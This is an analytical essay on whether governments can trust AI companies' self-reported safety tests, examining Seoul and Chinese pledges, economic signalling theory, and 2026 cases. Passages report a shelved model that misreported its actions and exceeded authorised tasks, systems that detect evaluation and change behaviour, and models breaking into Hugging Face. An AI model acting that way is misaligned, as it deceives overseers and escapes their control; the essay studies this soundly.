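# The credibility of self-reported AI safety testing in China and the United States

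## The pledges and what they require companies to report

In self-reported AI safety testing, a company tests its own AI model for danger and then publishes the results or files them with a government. The same company usually chooses the tests, runs them and writes the report. Developers in the United States and China have promised to do this testing under several voluntary pledges. The two most important here are the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and the AI Safety Commitments, which China's AI Industry Alliance (AIIA) issued in December 2024. A July 2025 text revises the Chinese commitments.

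A government worried about its rival's AI would like to rely on these reports. U.S. officials cannot observe safety tests at DeepSeek's offices, nor can Chinese officials do so at OpenAI's. Both have to work from what the companies choose to report, so it matters exactly what the companies promised to disclose.

### Tests, frameworks and system cards

A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model can do something that would cause serious harm if someone misused the model or nobody controlled it. Testers might give the model a mock computer network and count how often it breaks in, or ask it practical questions that someone growing a dangerous virus would face. Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, and the safety group Concordia AI published a list of such dangers in July 2025. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), the list covers cyberattack, biological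 and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, uncontrolled AI research by AI systems, strategic deception, self-replication and collusion between systems. The two organisations defined "red lines" and lower "early warning indicators" for these areas, and a companion report assessed 18 leading models for signs that any had crossed either threshold.

Many safety tests instead measure whether a model produces offensive text, leaks private data or refuses an improper request. The industry alliance's own AI Safety Benchmark examines content safety, data security and ethics, according to *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the state-backed institute that leads the Chinese commitments. A good score on refusals is weak evidence about capability, because the model may contain the knowledge it refuses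 to share, and a user who gets around the refusal can obtain it.

Both pledges use the term red-teaming, which means testing by people who play the attacker. CAICT describes a professional team that plans attacks from the attacker's point of view, tries to draw out secrets or push the model past its limits, and looks for weaknesses that only show up over a long conversation. The same model can score low or high depending on how much effort testers put into getting it to show its full ability, through better prompts, tools, computing time or extra training. This effort is called elicitation.

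Developers publish information about their safety testing in two kinds of document. A safety framework sets out which dangers a developer tests for, which results it counts as too dangerous, and what it then does. A system card reports the tests the developer ran on one named model and the limits it found. Without system cards, there is no record that a developer applied its framework. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published system cards or similar reports for some of their major releases. The article covers a survey by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which sensibly counted only specific results for named models as disclosures, and excluded general statements that a company had evaluated its model for safety.

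Anyone can download the trained parameters (the "weights") of an open-weight model and run it, whereas a closed model runs only on servers that its developer controls or licenses. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) contrasts Chinese developers, which have increasingly promoted open weights, with Anthropic and OpenAI, which keep the weights of their leading models to themselves. A foreign reader who doubts a report on an open-weight model can download the model and repeat the test without asking permission. But users can also modify the model and pass the modified version on, in which case the developer's report describes a different model from the one in use.

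### The Seoul commitments

The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is dated 21 May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the full text in an online archive of AI policy documents, lists the first 16 signatories. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere, G42, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and one Chinese company, Zhipu, now called Z.ai. The organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit, without success. In February 2025, days before the next summit in Paris, MLex (2025) reported four additions: the American companies Nvidia and Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI. This brought the total to 20 signatories, three of them Chinese.

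The core of the text is a four-step procedure. A signatory assesses its model's risks, including before deployment (clause I). It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, explains how it chose them, and monitors how close the model comes to them (clause II). It says which safeguards it will use to keep the risk below the threshold (clause III). It continues developing and deploying the model only if it judges that the remaining risk is low enough (clause IV). If no safeguard can reduce the risk enough, signatories promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

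Clause IV commits companies to stop when the risk that remains after safeguards crosses a threshold. This is weaker than a promise to stop when a model becomes too dangerous, which is how people often summarise it. A model that could help someone build a weapon may still go on sale if its developer believes that its filters will hold. The developer picks the threshold, runs the assessment and judges the filters, though governments may contribute to the thresholds "as appropriate". The drafters also wrote that it should be possible to assess whether a company has breached its thresholds. This matters to outside checkers because a threshold too vague to assess would not meet the pledge.

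The only document that signatories promised to publish by a set date was a safety framework, due by the Paris summit of February 2025. They also promised "public transparency" on how they carry out clauses I to VI, and to report publicly what their models can and cannot do and where people should and should not use them. This arguably includes test results, since clauses I and II are about testing. But the text does not list tests, mention system cards or require companies to publish results by the day of release. A company that published a framework and then a few general paragraphs about each model could reasonably argue that it had complied.

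Clause VII also lets signatories withhold information that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. They should still share the detail with "trusted actors", including their home government, which the text defines as the government of the country where the company has its headquarters. OpenAI would therefore give the fuller account of a test to the US government, and Zhipu would give its account to the Chinese government, but neither government would be entitled to see what the other received.

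The pledge covers only "frontier" systems, meaning general-purpose ones that match or exceed the most advanced models. A developer somewhat behind the leaders could say that its model is not covered, and nobody is responsible for deciding whether it is.

### The Chinese commitments

On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese companies endorsed the AIIA commitments (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #19*, 2025). The signatories were Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent, iFlytek, SenseTime, Megvii, 4Paradigm, 360, Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI, China Mobile, China Telecom's AI company and ByteDance's Volcano Engine. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) lists them by their registered names. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI are the only companies that have signed both pledges. No American company has signed the Chinese one.

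The membership omits some major developers. SemiAnalysis counted nine leading Chinese developers in its survey, and two of them, Moonshot (which makes the Kimi models) and StepFun, are neither among these 17 nor among the 20 Seoul signatories.

In the text's six commitments, companies promise to set up safety teams and manage risk (I), test models (II), protect training and operational data (III), secure their infrastructure (IV), be more transparent (V) and do research on frontier safety (VI). *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) found the language close to Seoul's, and in places identical, and concluded that the drafters had probably used Seoul as their model. That seems right for the general promises about red-teaming, transparency and research. The table lists the terms that affect what a company must test and report, along with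 a few where the Chinese text goes further.

| Subject | Seoul commitments | AIIA commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Models in scope | General-purpose models at or beyond the level of the most advanced | AI models generally, with priorities for large models |
| When to test | Before deployment, and "as appropriate" before and during training | Before each release or update |
| What to test for | Severe risks, which the company identifies | Understanding, reasoning and decision-making; performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law |
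| Danger limit | Thresholds for intolerable risk, with reasons and examples | "Realistic" risk baselines |
| Duty above the limit | No development or deployment if safeguards cannot bring the risk down | None |
| What to disclose | A safety framework, its implementation, and each model's capabilities and limitations | Governance measures, each model's capabilities and limitations, and potential risks |
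| Grounds for secrecy | Added risk; disproportionate harm to commercial secrets | None stated |
| Fuller account for governments | Yes, for trusted actors such as the home government | None |
| Role of outsiders | The company explains what role they have, if any | "Oversight of all stakeholders", with no procedure |
| Data and infrastructure | Protection of unreleased model weights | Two separate commitments, with penetration tests and incident response |
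| Open-weight release | No specific clause | "Appropriate" safety measures |

The Chinese text is stricter about timing, since it calls for red-team testing before every update as well as before release. However, testing how a model performs in healthcare, finance and law shows whether a hospital or a bank can depend on it, not whether it could help someone make a pathogen. A company could do everything in Commitment II without ever running a dangerous-capability test.

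The "risk baselines" in Commitment I come nearest to a threshold. The Chinese wording means baselines that fit practical needs, and each company sets its own. A company could treat its baseline as a line that no model may cross, but the text does not require this and attaches no consequence if a model crosses it. Singer suggests this may be because Beijing wanted AI to lift the economy and was trying to show that it would not overregulate, so red lines might have looked too restrictive. That explanation is hard to test. CAICT has since moved some way towards the Seoul commitments. Its 2026 report recommends that companies set criteria for how much frontier risk they will accept, and cites OpenAI's framework as an example. But this is only advice, and the pledge itself still has no danger threshold.

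In Commitment V, companies promise to disclose their "governance measures". A company can satisfy this by describing its safety committee and testing procedure without publishing any model's scores. The promise to inform the public about potential risks "through model documentation, service agreements, or others" does not require scores either. The Seoul text also has loose requirements for reporting results, but a Seoul framework at least gives readers a threshold, so they can ask where a given model stands against it.

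Both pledges are voluntary, and neither has a penalty for breaking it, though the Chinese pledge may be less voluntary in practice. CAICT sits under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and Singer points out that an earlier industry pledge from the same alliance became a foundation for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. CAICT also asked signatories to send details of their safety teams and evaluation datasets by 15 March 2025 and encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk. A Chinese company may therefore feel more pressure to respond than the pledge's text alone creates, but that pressure comes from its own government, and foreign readers do not see what the company submits.

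### The July 2025 text

On 26 July 2025, CAICT and several partner institutions released the China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. They are members of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of universities, laboratories and think tanks, and released the framework in that capacity. CnAISDA represents China among national AI safety institutes. Secrss' *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) reprints CAICT's announcement, which includes the full text.

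The first five commitments did not change. In the sixth, companies now also promise to assess how people might abuse AI systems in "frontier fields" and to prevent abuse in "high-risk scenarios". The drafters did not specify the fields or scenarios, and they dropped the earlier mention of AI agents and robots. A new seventh commitment covers international dialogue and the exchange of experience in assessing risk. The commitments still include no threshold and no duty to halt.

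Observers disagree about what kind of document this was. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) called it a "second round of commitments" and noted that DeepSeek was conspicuously absent. If so, China's best-known developer had declined to renew its promise. Others see the document as a work plan for the alliance's next steps, in which case no company had yet had occasion to sign it.

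Neither account fits the record very well. The July framework is written as a pledge, with seven commitments and some new content, so it is more than a "work plan". But the members of CnAISDA launched it, and they are institutions, not AI companies. In its announcement, CAICT described working with "signatory companies" to put the framework into practice through disclosure and test verification, as if the companies that signed in December 2024 were automatically included. Concordia AI reported five new signatories at the time of the July launch (Honor, Sangfor, Vivo, Qi An-Xin and ZTE), which brought the total to 22. CAICT's 2026 report lists those 22 under the December 2024 commitments and mentions the July framework separately, without signatories. There seems to have been no separate signing that DeepSeek could have skipped, and its name remains on the original pledge. Its apparent absence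 in July is therefore poor evidence that it changed its position.

CAICT has continued to produce pledges. In November 2026 it led 20 founding organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi, in issuing a convention on AI agents. *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) lists eight measures, ranging from security defences to industrial integration, but publishing test results is not among them.

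### From the promise to the foreign reader

A company makes a promise, runs a test and reports the result before a foreign official judges it, and each stage can leave out something the official needs. Neither pledge prescribes a particular test, so a company may keep its promise without running the one the official cares about. Even well-placed readers get this wrong. CAICT's 2026 report says the Seoul signatories promised to complete "designated tests" before release, but the Seoul text designates none.

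A company may also test its models without reporting the results. In September 2025, a person familiar with the matter told the South China Morning Post that DeepSeek had internally evaluated its models for frontier risks (*DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says*, 2025). The newspaper added that Chinese companies, unlike American ones, do not announce the details. If the source was right, DeepSeek ran the tests, but foreign readers could not use the results. The claim also rests on one unnamed person, and a foreign government has to rely on roughly the same kind of evidence when no report exists.

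A published report may still be hard to use. CAICT itself complains that results from different institutions are hard to compare because the industry has no agreed tests, datasets or measures. A third party's scorecard does not always add independent evidence either. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) tracks which developers have delivered on the pledge, but its top grade for carrying out a framework depends on the company's own answers to a survey.

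When a report does reach foreign readers, to decide whether to trust it, they have to judge separately whether it is honest, complete and accurate. An honest report gives the results the developer obtained, without misdescribing them. A complete report leaves out no relevant test, result, model or incident. In an accurate report, the test results match what the model can and will do outside the test.

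Suppose a company decides that a model is too dangerous to release if it correctly answers more than 50 out of 100 questions about growing dangerous viruses. Its staff type in the questions as written and give the model no tools. The model gets 31 right, and the company publishes that score along with every other test it ran. Six months later, a university group gives the same model a search engine and some extra training, and it gets 64. The company's report was honest and complete, but it was inaccurate from the day it came out because the model already had the ability. The company was as mistaken about its own model as any foreign official who believed the report. The report would have been dishonest if the staff had seen the model score 64 and published 31, and incomplete if they had run a second test with the search engine and left it out.

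## When a statement by an interested party should be believed

An official reads that a foreign company's AI model answered 31 of 100 virus questions correctly. The official did not see the test and knows that the company gains if people believe the number. Economists have studied this kind of problem since the 1970s, using models in which a sender knows something and a receiver has to act without knowing it. Here the sender is an AI developer and the receiver is a rival government.

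In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, the economist Navin Kartik divides most research on strategic communication into two approaches. In one, the sender can say anything and the receiver cannot check it. In the other, the sender can hide information but cannot lie. Safety reports fall somewhere between the two.

### What a costless statement can convey

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and faces no penalty if it turns out to be false. A press release that calls a model safe comes close to this if nobody outside the company can test the model. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that cheap talk can still convey information, but only roughly. The speaker in effect reveals a range that contains the truth, and the ranges get wider as the speaker's and listener's interests diverge.

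Suppose a model's danger runs from 0 to 100 and the government thinks every value equally likely. The government wants restrictions that match the true danger, and the developer wants them 10 points looser. If the government believed the developer's reports, a developer with a model at 50 would report 40 and get exactly what it wanted. But the government would expect this and add the 10 points back, so the developer would report an even lower number, and soon the government could learn nothing from a precise number.

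A report of only "low" or "high" can still be believed, though. If "low" means 0 to 70 and "high" means 70 to 100, the government sets restrictions at the middle of each range, 35 for "low" and 85 for "high". A developer with a model at 70 would like restrictions of 60, which is 25 points from either response, so it has no preference between the two. Developers with safer models prefer "low", and those with more dangerous models prefer "high". No developer gains by lying, so the government can believe the report. But it learns little, because a model at 65 also counts as "low".

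If the developer wanted restrictions only 5 points looser, it could credibly distinguish three levels of danger. At 25 points or more it cannot credibly distinguish any, and the government should ignore the report. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, fixed some errors in the original proof, but the theorem stands.)

Real developers may be harder to believe than this one, which at least wanted tighter restrictions on a more dangerous model. A company that wants no restrictions, however dangerous its model is, will always report "low", so the government learns nothing from its report. Few companies are that indifferent, because an accident would hurt them too, and so would a customer or former employee who exposed a false report. But these harms have to be large enough to matter. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*,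 added a cost of misreporting to the cheap-talk model and found that, as the cost shrinks, the outcome gets arbitrarily close to that of pure cheap talk. Neither pledge carries a penalty, so any such cost has to come from somewhere else.

Sobel and Crawford also assumed that the sender already has its information. Pei (2015), in *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, studied a sender who has to obtain it, usually at some expense. A developer deciding whether to pay for a month of dangerous-capability testing is in that position. If it expects foreign readers to ignore a good result and punish a bad one, it has less reason to run the test. Disbelief can therefore reduce the amount of testing as well as the value of the reports.

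### Why silence is not always bad news

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate papers of 1981, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They argued that a company with a good result will publish it, readers will then think worse of the companies that stay silent, and in the end almost everyone will publish. Applied to safety tests, their argument needs five premises:

1. Every developer has run the test, and readers know this.
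2. A developer can publish its result in a form that readers can check, so it can stay silent but cannot lie.
3. Publishing costs nothing.
4. Readers know that every developer wants its model to look as safe as possible.
5. When a developer stays silent, readers ask which developers would have had a reason to.

If five developers have models with danger scores of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and all of them stay silent, readers can only assume the average, 50. The models at 10 and 30 then seem more dangerous than they are, so their developers publish. Readers now know that the silent developers are the other three, whose scores average 70, so the developer at 50 publishes to avoid being judged by that average. The remaining two average 80, so the developer at 70 publishes too. Only the developer at 90 has nothing to gain by publishing, and readers can work out its score from its silence. Economists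 call this process unravelling.

If the argument that silence implies a bad result held for AI, developers would publish their safety results to protect their reputations, and governments would hardly need pledges. But SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only a small fraction of Chinese releases, so at least one of the argument's premises must be wrong. It matters which one, because an official who assumes that every silent company is hiding a bad result will sometimes accuse a company that never ran the test.

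In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), the accounting scholar Ronald Dye dropped the first premise. In his model, readers do not know whether a company has the information, and a company without it cannot prove that it has nothing. Suppose the example also includes five developers who never ran the test, and their models have the same spread of danger levels. The tested developers at 10, 30 and 50 still publish, but those at 70 and 90 now stay silent, as do the five untested ones. The seven silent developers' models have an average danger of about 59, so readers assume that level for each. The model at 70 therefore looks 11 points safer than it is, and the one at 90 looks 31 points safer.

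The most serious problem for AI safety reports is probably that readers seldom know whether a result exists, because neither pledge names a required test. Without the South China Morning Post's one unnamed source, foreign readers could not have known whether DeepSeek was silent about tests it had run or had run none. Requiring every developer to run a particular test would help even without requiring publication, if readers could trust companies to comply, because readers would then know that silent companies had a result.

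Publishing can also have drawbacks. A detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen might help an attacker, and test results sometimes reveal how a company trained its model. In the earlier example of five developers, when only those at 70 and 90 are still silent, readers assume 80 for both. The developer at 70 would look 10 points safer if it published, but it will stay silent if the drawbacks outweigh that gain. The Seoul text's exemptions for risk and commercial secrets are reasonable, but they also give the developer at 90 a respectable excuse for staying silent.

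Readers often cannot check what a company publishes about a closed model. When they cannot, a score in a system card is just another claim that the company could make whether or not it was true.

A developer with nothing to hide can also mislead readers if its model behaves differently in tests. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that forced disclosure works well when a trade secret is all that stops an overseer from understanding a system, as with the software some US courts use in sentencing, but badly when a system detects that it is being evaluated and adjusts its behaviour. In that case, even the company's complete files would contain misleading results. Rost was the only person to rate the cases and offers this pattern as a hypothesis.

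### How far a good report should move the reader

The more often developers would report a pass for a dangerous model, the less a reader can learn from a reported pass. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the size of this effect.

In a hypothetical group of 200 models, 100 are safe and 100 are dangerous. Before reading any reports, an official should give each model a 50% chance of being safe. Developers report a pass for 95 of the safe models, since even a safe model occasionally fails. If they also report a pass for 90 of the dangerous ones, 95 of the 185 passing reports are about safe models, so a passing report should raise the official's estimate from 50% to about 51%. If they report a pass for only 10 of the dangerous ones, 95 of the 105 passing reports are about safe models, and the estimate should rise to about 90%.

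Safe models pass equally often in the two cases, so a company gains little credibility abroad by showing that its safe models pass. To be believed, it has to show that an unsafe model would have failed and that the company would have reported the failure.

The figure of 10 must include every dangerous model that gets a good report, whatever the reason. If the test wrongly passes 10 of the 100 dangerous models and developers misreport half of the 90 failures as passes, 55 dangerous models will have passing reports, and the chance that a model with a passing report is safe is only 63%. Honest reporting doesn't make up for a weak test. If the test misses 90 of the 100 dangerous models, the official should be only 51% confident that a model with a passing report is safe, even if the official trusts the company completely.

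Two officials can also read the same report and reasonably disagree. An official who gave a rival's model only a 10% chance of being safe should raise that to 51% after the stronger kind of report. That official will still be far less confident than a colleague who started at 50% and read the same report, but this does not mean the more suspicious official ignored the evidence.

### Signals that cost something

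If a company could make the same statement whether or not it was true, its actions might be more convincing. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) gives the classic account of how actions can convey information. Employers can see an applicant's degree but not their ability. If able people find it easier to get degrees, there can be a level of education that is worth the trouble only for them. Employers can then infer ability from the degree, even if the course taught nothing useful.

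An act is informative only if a sincere sender is more willing to do it than an insincere one. The common summary, that costly signals are credible, omits this condition. Suppose a developer spends $10 million on a safety centre. A careless developer might spend the same for the publicity. Now suppose a developer lets an outside group choose any test in its system card and repeat it. This would take an honest developer some staff time, but it would expose one that had invented its results. Allowing the repeat test is therefore much more convincing than funding the centre, although it costs less.

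The political scientist James Fearon applied the idea to foreign policy in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997). He distinguished between sinking costs, where a leader spends money up front, for example by mobilising troops, and tying hands, where a leader makes a public commitment that voters will punish them for breaking. In his model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this makes war more likely because it is hard to retreat from a public commitment. A developer that publishes a danger threshold is trying to tie its hands. It succeeds only if somebody can tell when an AI model has crossed the threshold and can penalise the company for ignoring it.

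In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), CSET, a research centre on security and technology at Georgetown University, applied these ideas to AI and added two mechanisms to Fearon's two. The sender bears installment costs over time, as when a country accepts continuing verification of its AI systems or accounting for the chips in its data centres. The sender bears reducible costs up front but can recover them later, as with investment in models that are easier to interpret. CSET's examples of tying hands include public commitments to test AI models, so the Seoul and AIIA commitments would both count.

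The scheme usefully sorts signals by when the sender bears the cost, but a reader also needs to know whether a less careful company would have sent the same signal. This is hard to judge because the act that sends the signal often also brings the company money. CSET warns that commercial actors may think about costs differently from governments, and that officials may misread signals when they don't know the technology well.

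Two decisions in 2026 show how hard it is to know when to believe an interested party. Z.ai postponed releasing a model's weights and OpenAI cancelled a model, and both companies gave safety as the reason.

### Z.ai's delay of the GLM-5.3 weights

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 and announced that it would hold back the weights for two weeks. The company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it needed time to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*, a Reuters report in The Standard, quotes Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly justifying such a delay on safety grounds.

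The delay probably cost Z.ai very little, because it was already selling access to the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, listed subscriptions at $18 to $168 a month and paid access for software developers. Z.ai said it would reserve the most sensitive cybersecurity functions for verified users, but everyone else could pay for the rest of the model or wait for the free download. The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026), published on a little-known site, says the previous model was also available on the paid plan before anyone could download it. If that is right, Z.ai was already in the habit of selling access before releasing weights, and in August it only gave a new reason for doing so.

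Z.ai uploaded the weights on 25 August, 11 days after the announcement and three days ahead of schedule, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*, a review on an Italian technology site.

Outsiders could see that Z.ai withheld the weights and later released them, but they could not see the security assessment that was supposed to justify the wait. The model card published with the weights, *GLM-5.3*, gives scores on three hacking benchmarks and describes the settings in some detail, so others can try to reproduce the scores. It does not report what the security assessment tested or found, so a reader cannot tell whether any result would have led Z.ai to wait longer.

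It is also unclear how much an assessment could have achieved. Z.ai acknowledged that it cannot control how people modify or use the model once the weights are public. Its systems for screening requests and monitoring the model's work run on its own servers, so someone who downloads the model can run it without them. The downloaded model is still trained to refuse malicious tasks, but users can retrain it. The delay may have helped defenders by giving selected security partners a head start in looking for flaws, but it did little to limit what an attacker could do from 25 August onwards.

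A company that calls its own product dangerous is usually speaking against its interests, which is a reason to believe it. Hacking ability is an exception, because the same score measures both the danger and the quality of the product. Z.ai's warning was also good advertising for GLM-5.3, because it came with the news that the model had scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws, against 83.8% for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. But Z.ai also published its model's much weaker result on ExploitBench, which involves turning flaws into working attacks. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on that test, and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%.

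The licence raises similar doubts. Z.ai had released earlier models under the permissive MIT licence. *Latest open artifacts (#24)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) reports that the new licence requires companies that sell access to the model to pass a "security review" if they and their affiliates have revenue above $10 billion a year. Z.ai decides what the review involves. Vetting large hosts might do some good, since they serve many users. But a hacker who runs the model on a rented server needs no review, and the clause also restrains the cloud companies best placed to resell Z.ai's model. Brand and Lambert note that Moonshot and MiniMax have also tightened their licences by requiring commercial agreements from some users.

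Z.ai did take one risk by boasting about hacking ability. Axios reported that the Trump administration seemed to be considering rules for open models, and such a boast from a Chinese company makes those rules more likely. Three days after the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to Z.ai's announcement and warned that open models of this kind would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Brockman is also an interested party, since OpenAI sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's.

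A careless company in Z.ai's position might well have delayed the weights too. One could guess that a careful company would have delayed them with 80% probability and a careless one with 60%. A reader who initially thought Z.ai was equally likely to be careful or careless should then put the probability that it is careful at 57%. The delay may become more informative later, because Z.ai has now said publicly that strong hacking ability is a reason to wait. If it releases a more capable model without waiting, its critics can ask why.

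### OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. OpenAI confirmed this the same day (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Internal tests had found the model more deceptive than its predecessor. It sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

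OpenAI gave up more than Z.ai did. It scrapped GPT-6.1, a finished or nearly finished model that it had meant to put into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, and the news came out a day before its annual developer conference. But customers had alternatives. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* notes that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more GPT-6 models the week before, and that a spokesperson promised more soon. Outsiders cannot say how many sales GPT-6.1 would have added.

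The public had to take OpenAI's word for what the tests of GPT-6.1 Astra found. Jain told the Journal that the model had done worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, but according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, the Journal's report did not identify the evaluations. The coverage also did not give any scores or the standard the model had to meet. A sceptic can download GLM-5.3 and measure its hacking ability, but GPT-6.1 Astra was not available to download or buy.

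A company with no interest in safety might also have held this model back, because businesses do not want a coding agent that exceeds its instructions and then gives a false account of its work. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model had improved in other ways and was less inclined to give up on hard tasks, but persistence adds little to the appeal of an agent that ignores limits. OpenAI also needed to look careful. Its models had broken into the developer platform Hugging Face in July, it had disclosed several other incidents since, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had just endorsed calls for slower development. Safety is also a more flattering reason for cancelling a model than high running costs or disappointing performance, if either played a part.

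Still, the content of the admission counts in OpenAI's favour. OpenAI had little reason to invent this fault, because deceptiveness does not attract customers the way hacking ability might, and competitors and regulators can use the admission against the company. If a careful company would have cancelled the model with 80% probability and a careless one with 40%, a reader who thought OpenAI equally likely to be either should now put the probability that it is careful at 67%. These numbers are guesses, like those for Z.ai, and a reader who thinks the model had no commercial prospects should raise the 40%.

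The cancellation is moderate evidence that OpenAI will sometimes act on a bad test result. A Chinese official can infer much less from it about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released, because a company willing to stop a model that fails its tests may still have tests that miss problems.

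## Which companies have kept the pledges

Anyone can check whether a company has published a document it promised, but a company can skip a promised pre-release model test without outsiders noticing. Researchers who score companies on their pledges can therefore say much more about what the companies published than about what they did.

### The White House commitments of 2023

The first thorough scoring exercise covered the White House voluntary commitments, which predate the Seoul pledge. Seven American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made these eight commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments included red-teaming models, protecting model weights, sharing information about risks and reporting publicly on capabilities and safety. No Chinese company took part.

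Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the pledge's own wording (*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*). They scored all 16 companies using only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to the pledge's vague wording. Officials from rival governments will probably disagree more often than these two colleagues, who were working from the same documents.

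Wang and colleagues reported an average score of 52% in their abstract. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple scored lowest, with 13%. The average is slightly inflated because half of the 16 companies got full marks for watermarking audio and images even though their models produced neither.

Only five of the 16 companies got the point for reporting their safety evaluations: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All 16 got the point for reporting what their models can do, which also helps sell the models. Microsoft came fourth overall, with 73%, without the point for safety evaluations, and OpenAI came first without the point for reporting its model's limitations. A company's total score is therefore a poor guide to whether it reports its tests.

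A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company did nothing. A company that spent a year attacking its own model and published nothing would get no points for red-teaming, while one that ran a weak test and described it well might get some. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. Companies may have had legitimate reasons to publish nothing about the other seven. Eleven scored zero for protecting model weights, for example, but a company with good security would have reason to keep the details private.

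Public reporting is different because the companies promised the disclosure itself. They said their reports would include the safety evaluations they had conducted, so the 11 companies that did not earn the point for this appear to have broken part of their promise. Some may have a defence, because the pledge let companies withhold results that would be irresponsible to disclose and applied only to new models more powerful than existing ones. A few signatories hardly develop models and may have had nothing to report.

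Companies' own accounts of their compliance are not conclusive either. Salesforce said it rewarded outsiders who find flaws, but it did not specify that its reward programme covered AI systems, so the researchers did not award it the point. They preferred Anthropic's approach, a web page that lists each commitment beside the action the company says it took. The page gives sceptics specific claims to check, though it does not prove that Anthropic took those actions.

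### The Seoul commitments

The Seoul pledge is easier to check on one point, because signatories had to publish a safety framework by February 2025. The best recent evidence comes from the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using 37 indicators in six areas, and sent each company a 35-question survey. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied.

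The institute then had the companies graded by seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. It also gave the experts summaries of Chinese regulation so that they would not judge Chinese companies purely by Western habits of disclosure. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and not every expert graded every area. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each area and then averaged the area grades.

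The table shows the results relevant to the pledges. The safety frameworks grade covers a company's published rules, and the risk assessment grade covers the tests it has run and documented.

| Company | Country | Signed Seoul commitments | Published framework | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | Yes | Yes | B- | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | US | Yes | Yes | C+ | C+ | C |
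| Google DeepMind | US | Yes (as Google) | Yes | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | US | Yes | Yes | C- | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | US | Yes | Yes | D | D- | F |
| Z.ai | China | Yes | No | D- | F | D- |
| Alibaba | China | No | No | D- | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | China | No | No | F | F | F |
| Mistral | France | Yes | No | F | F | F |

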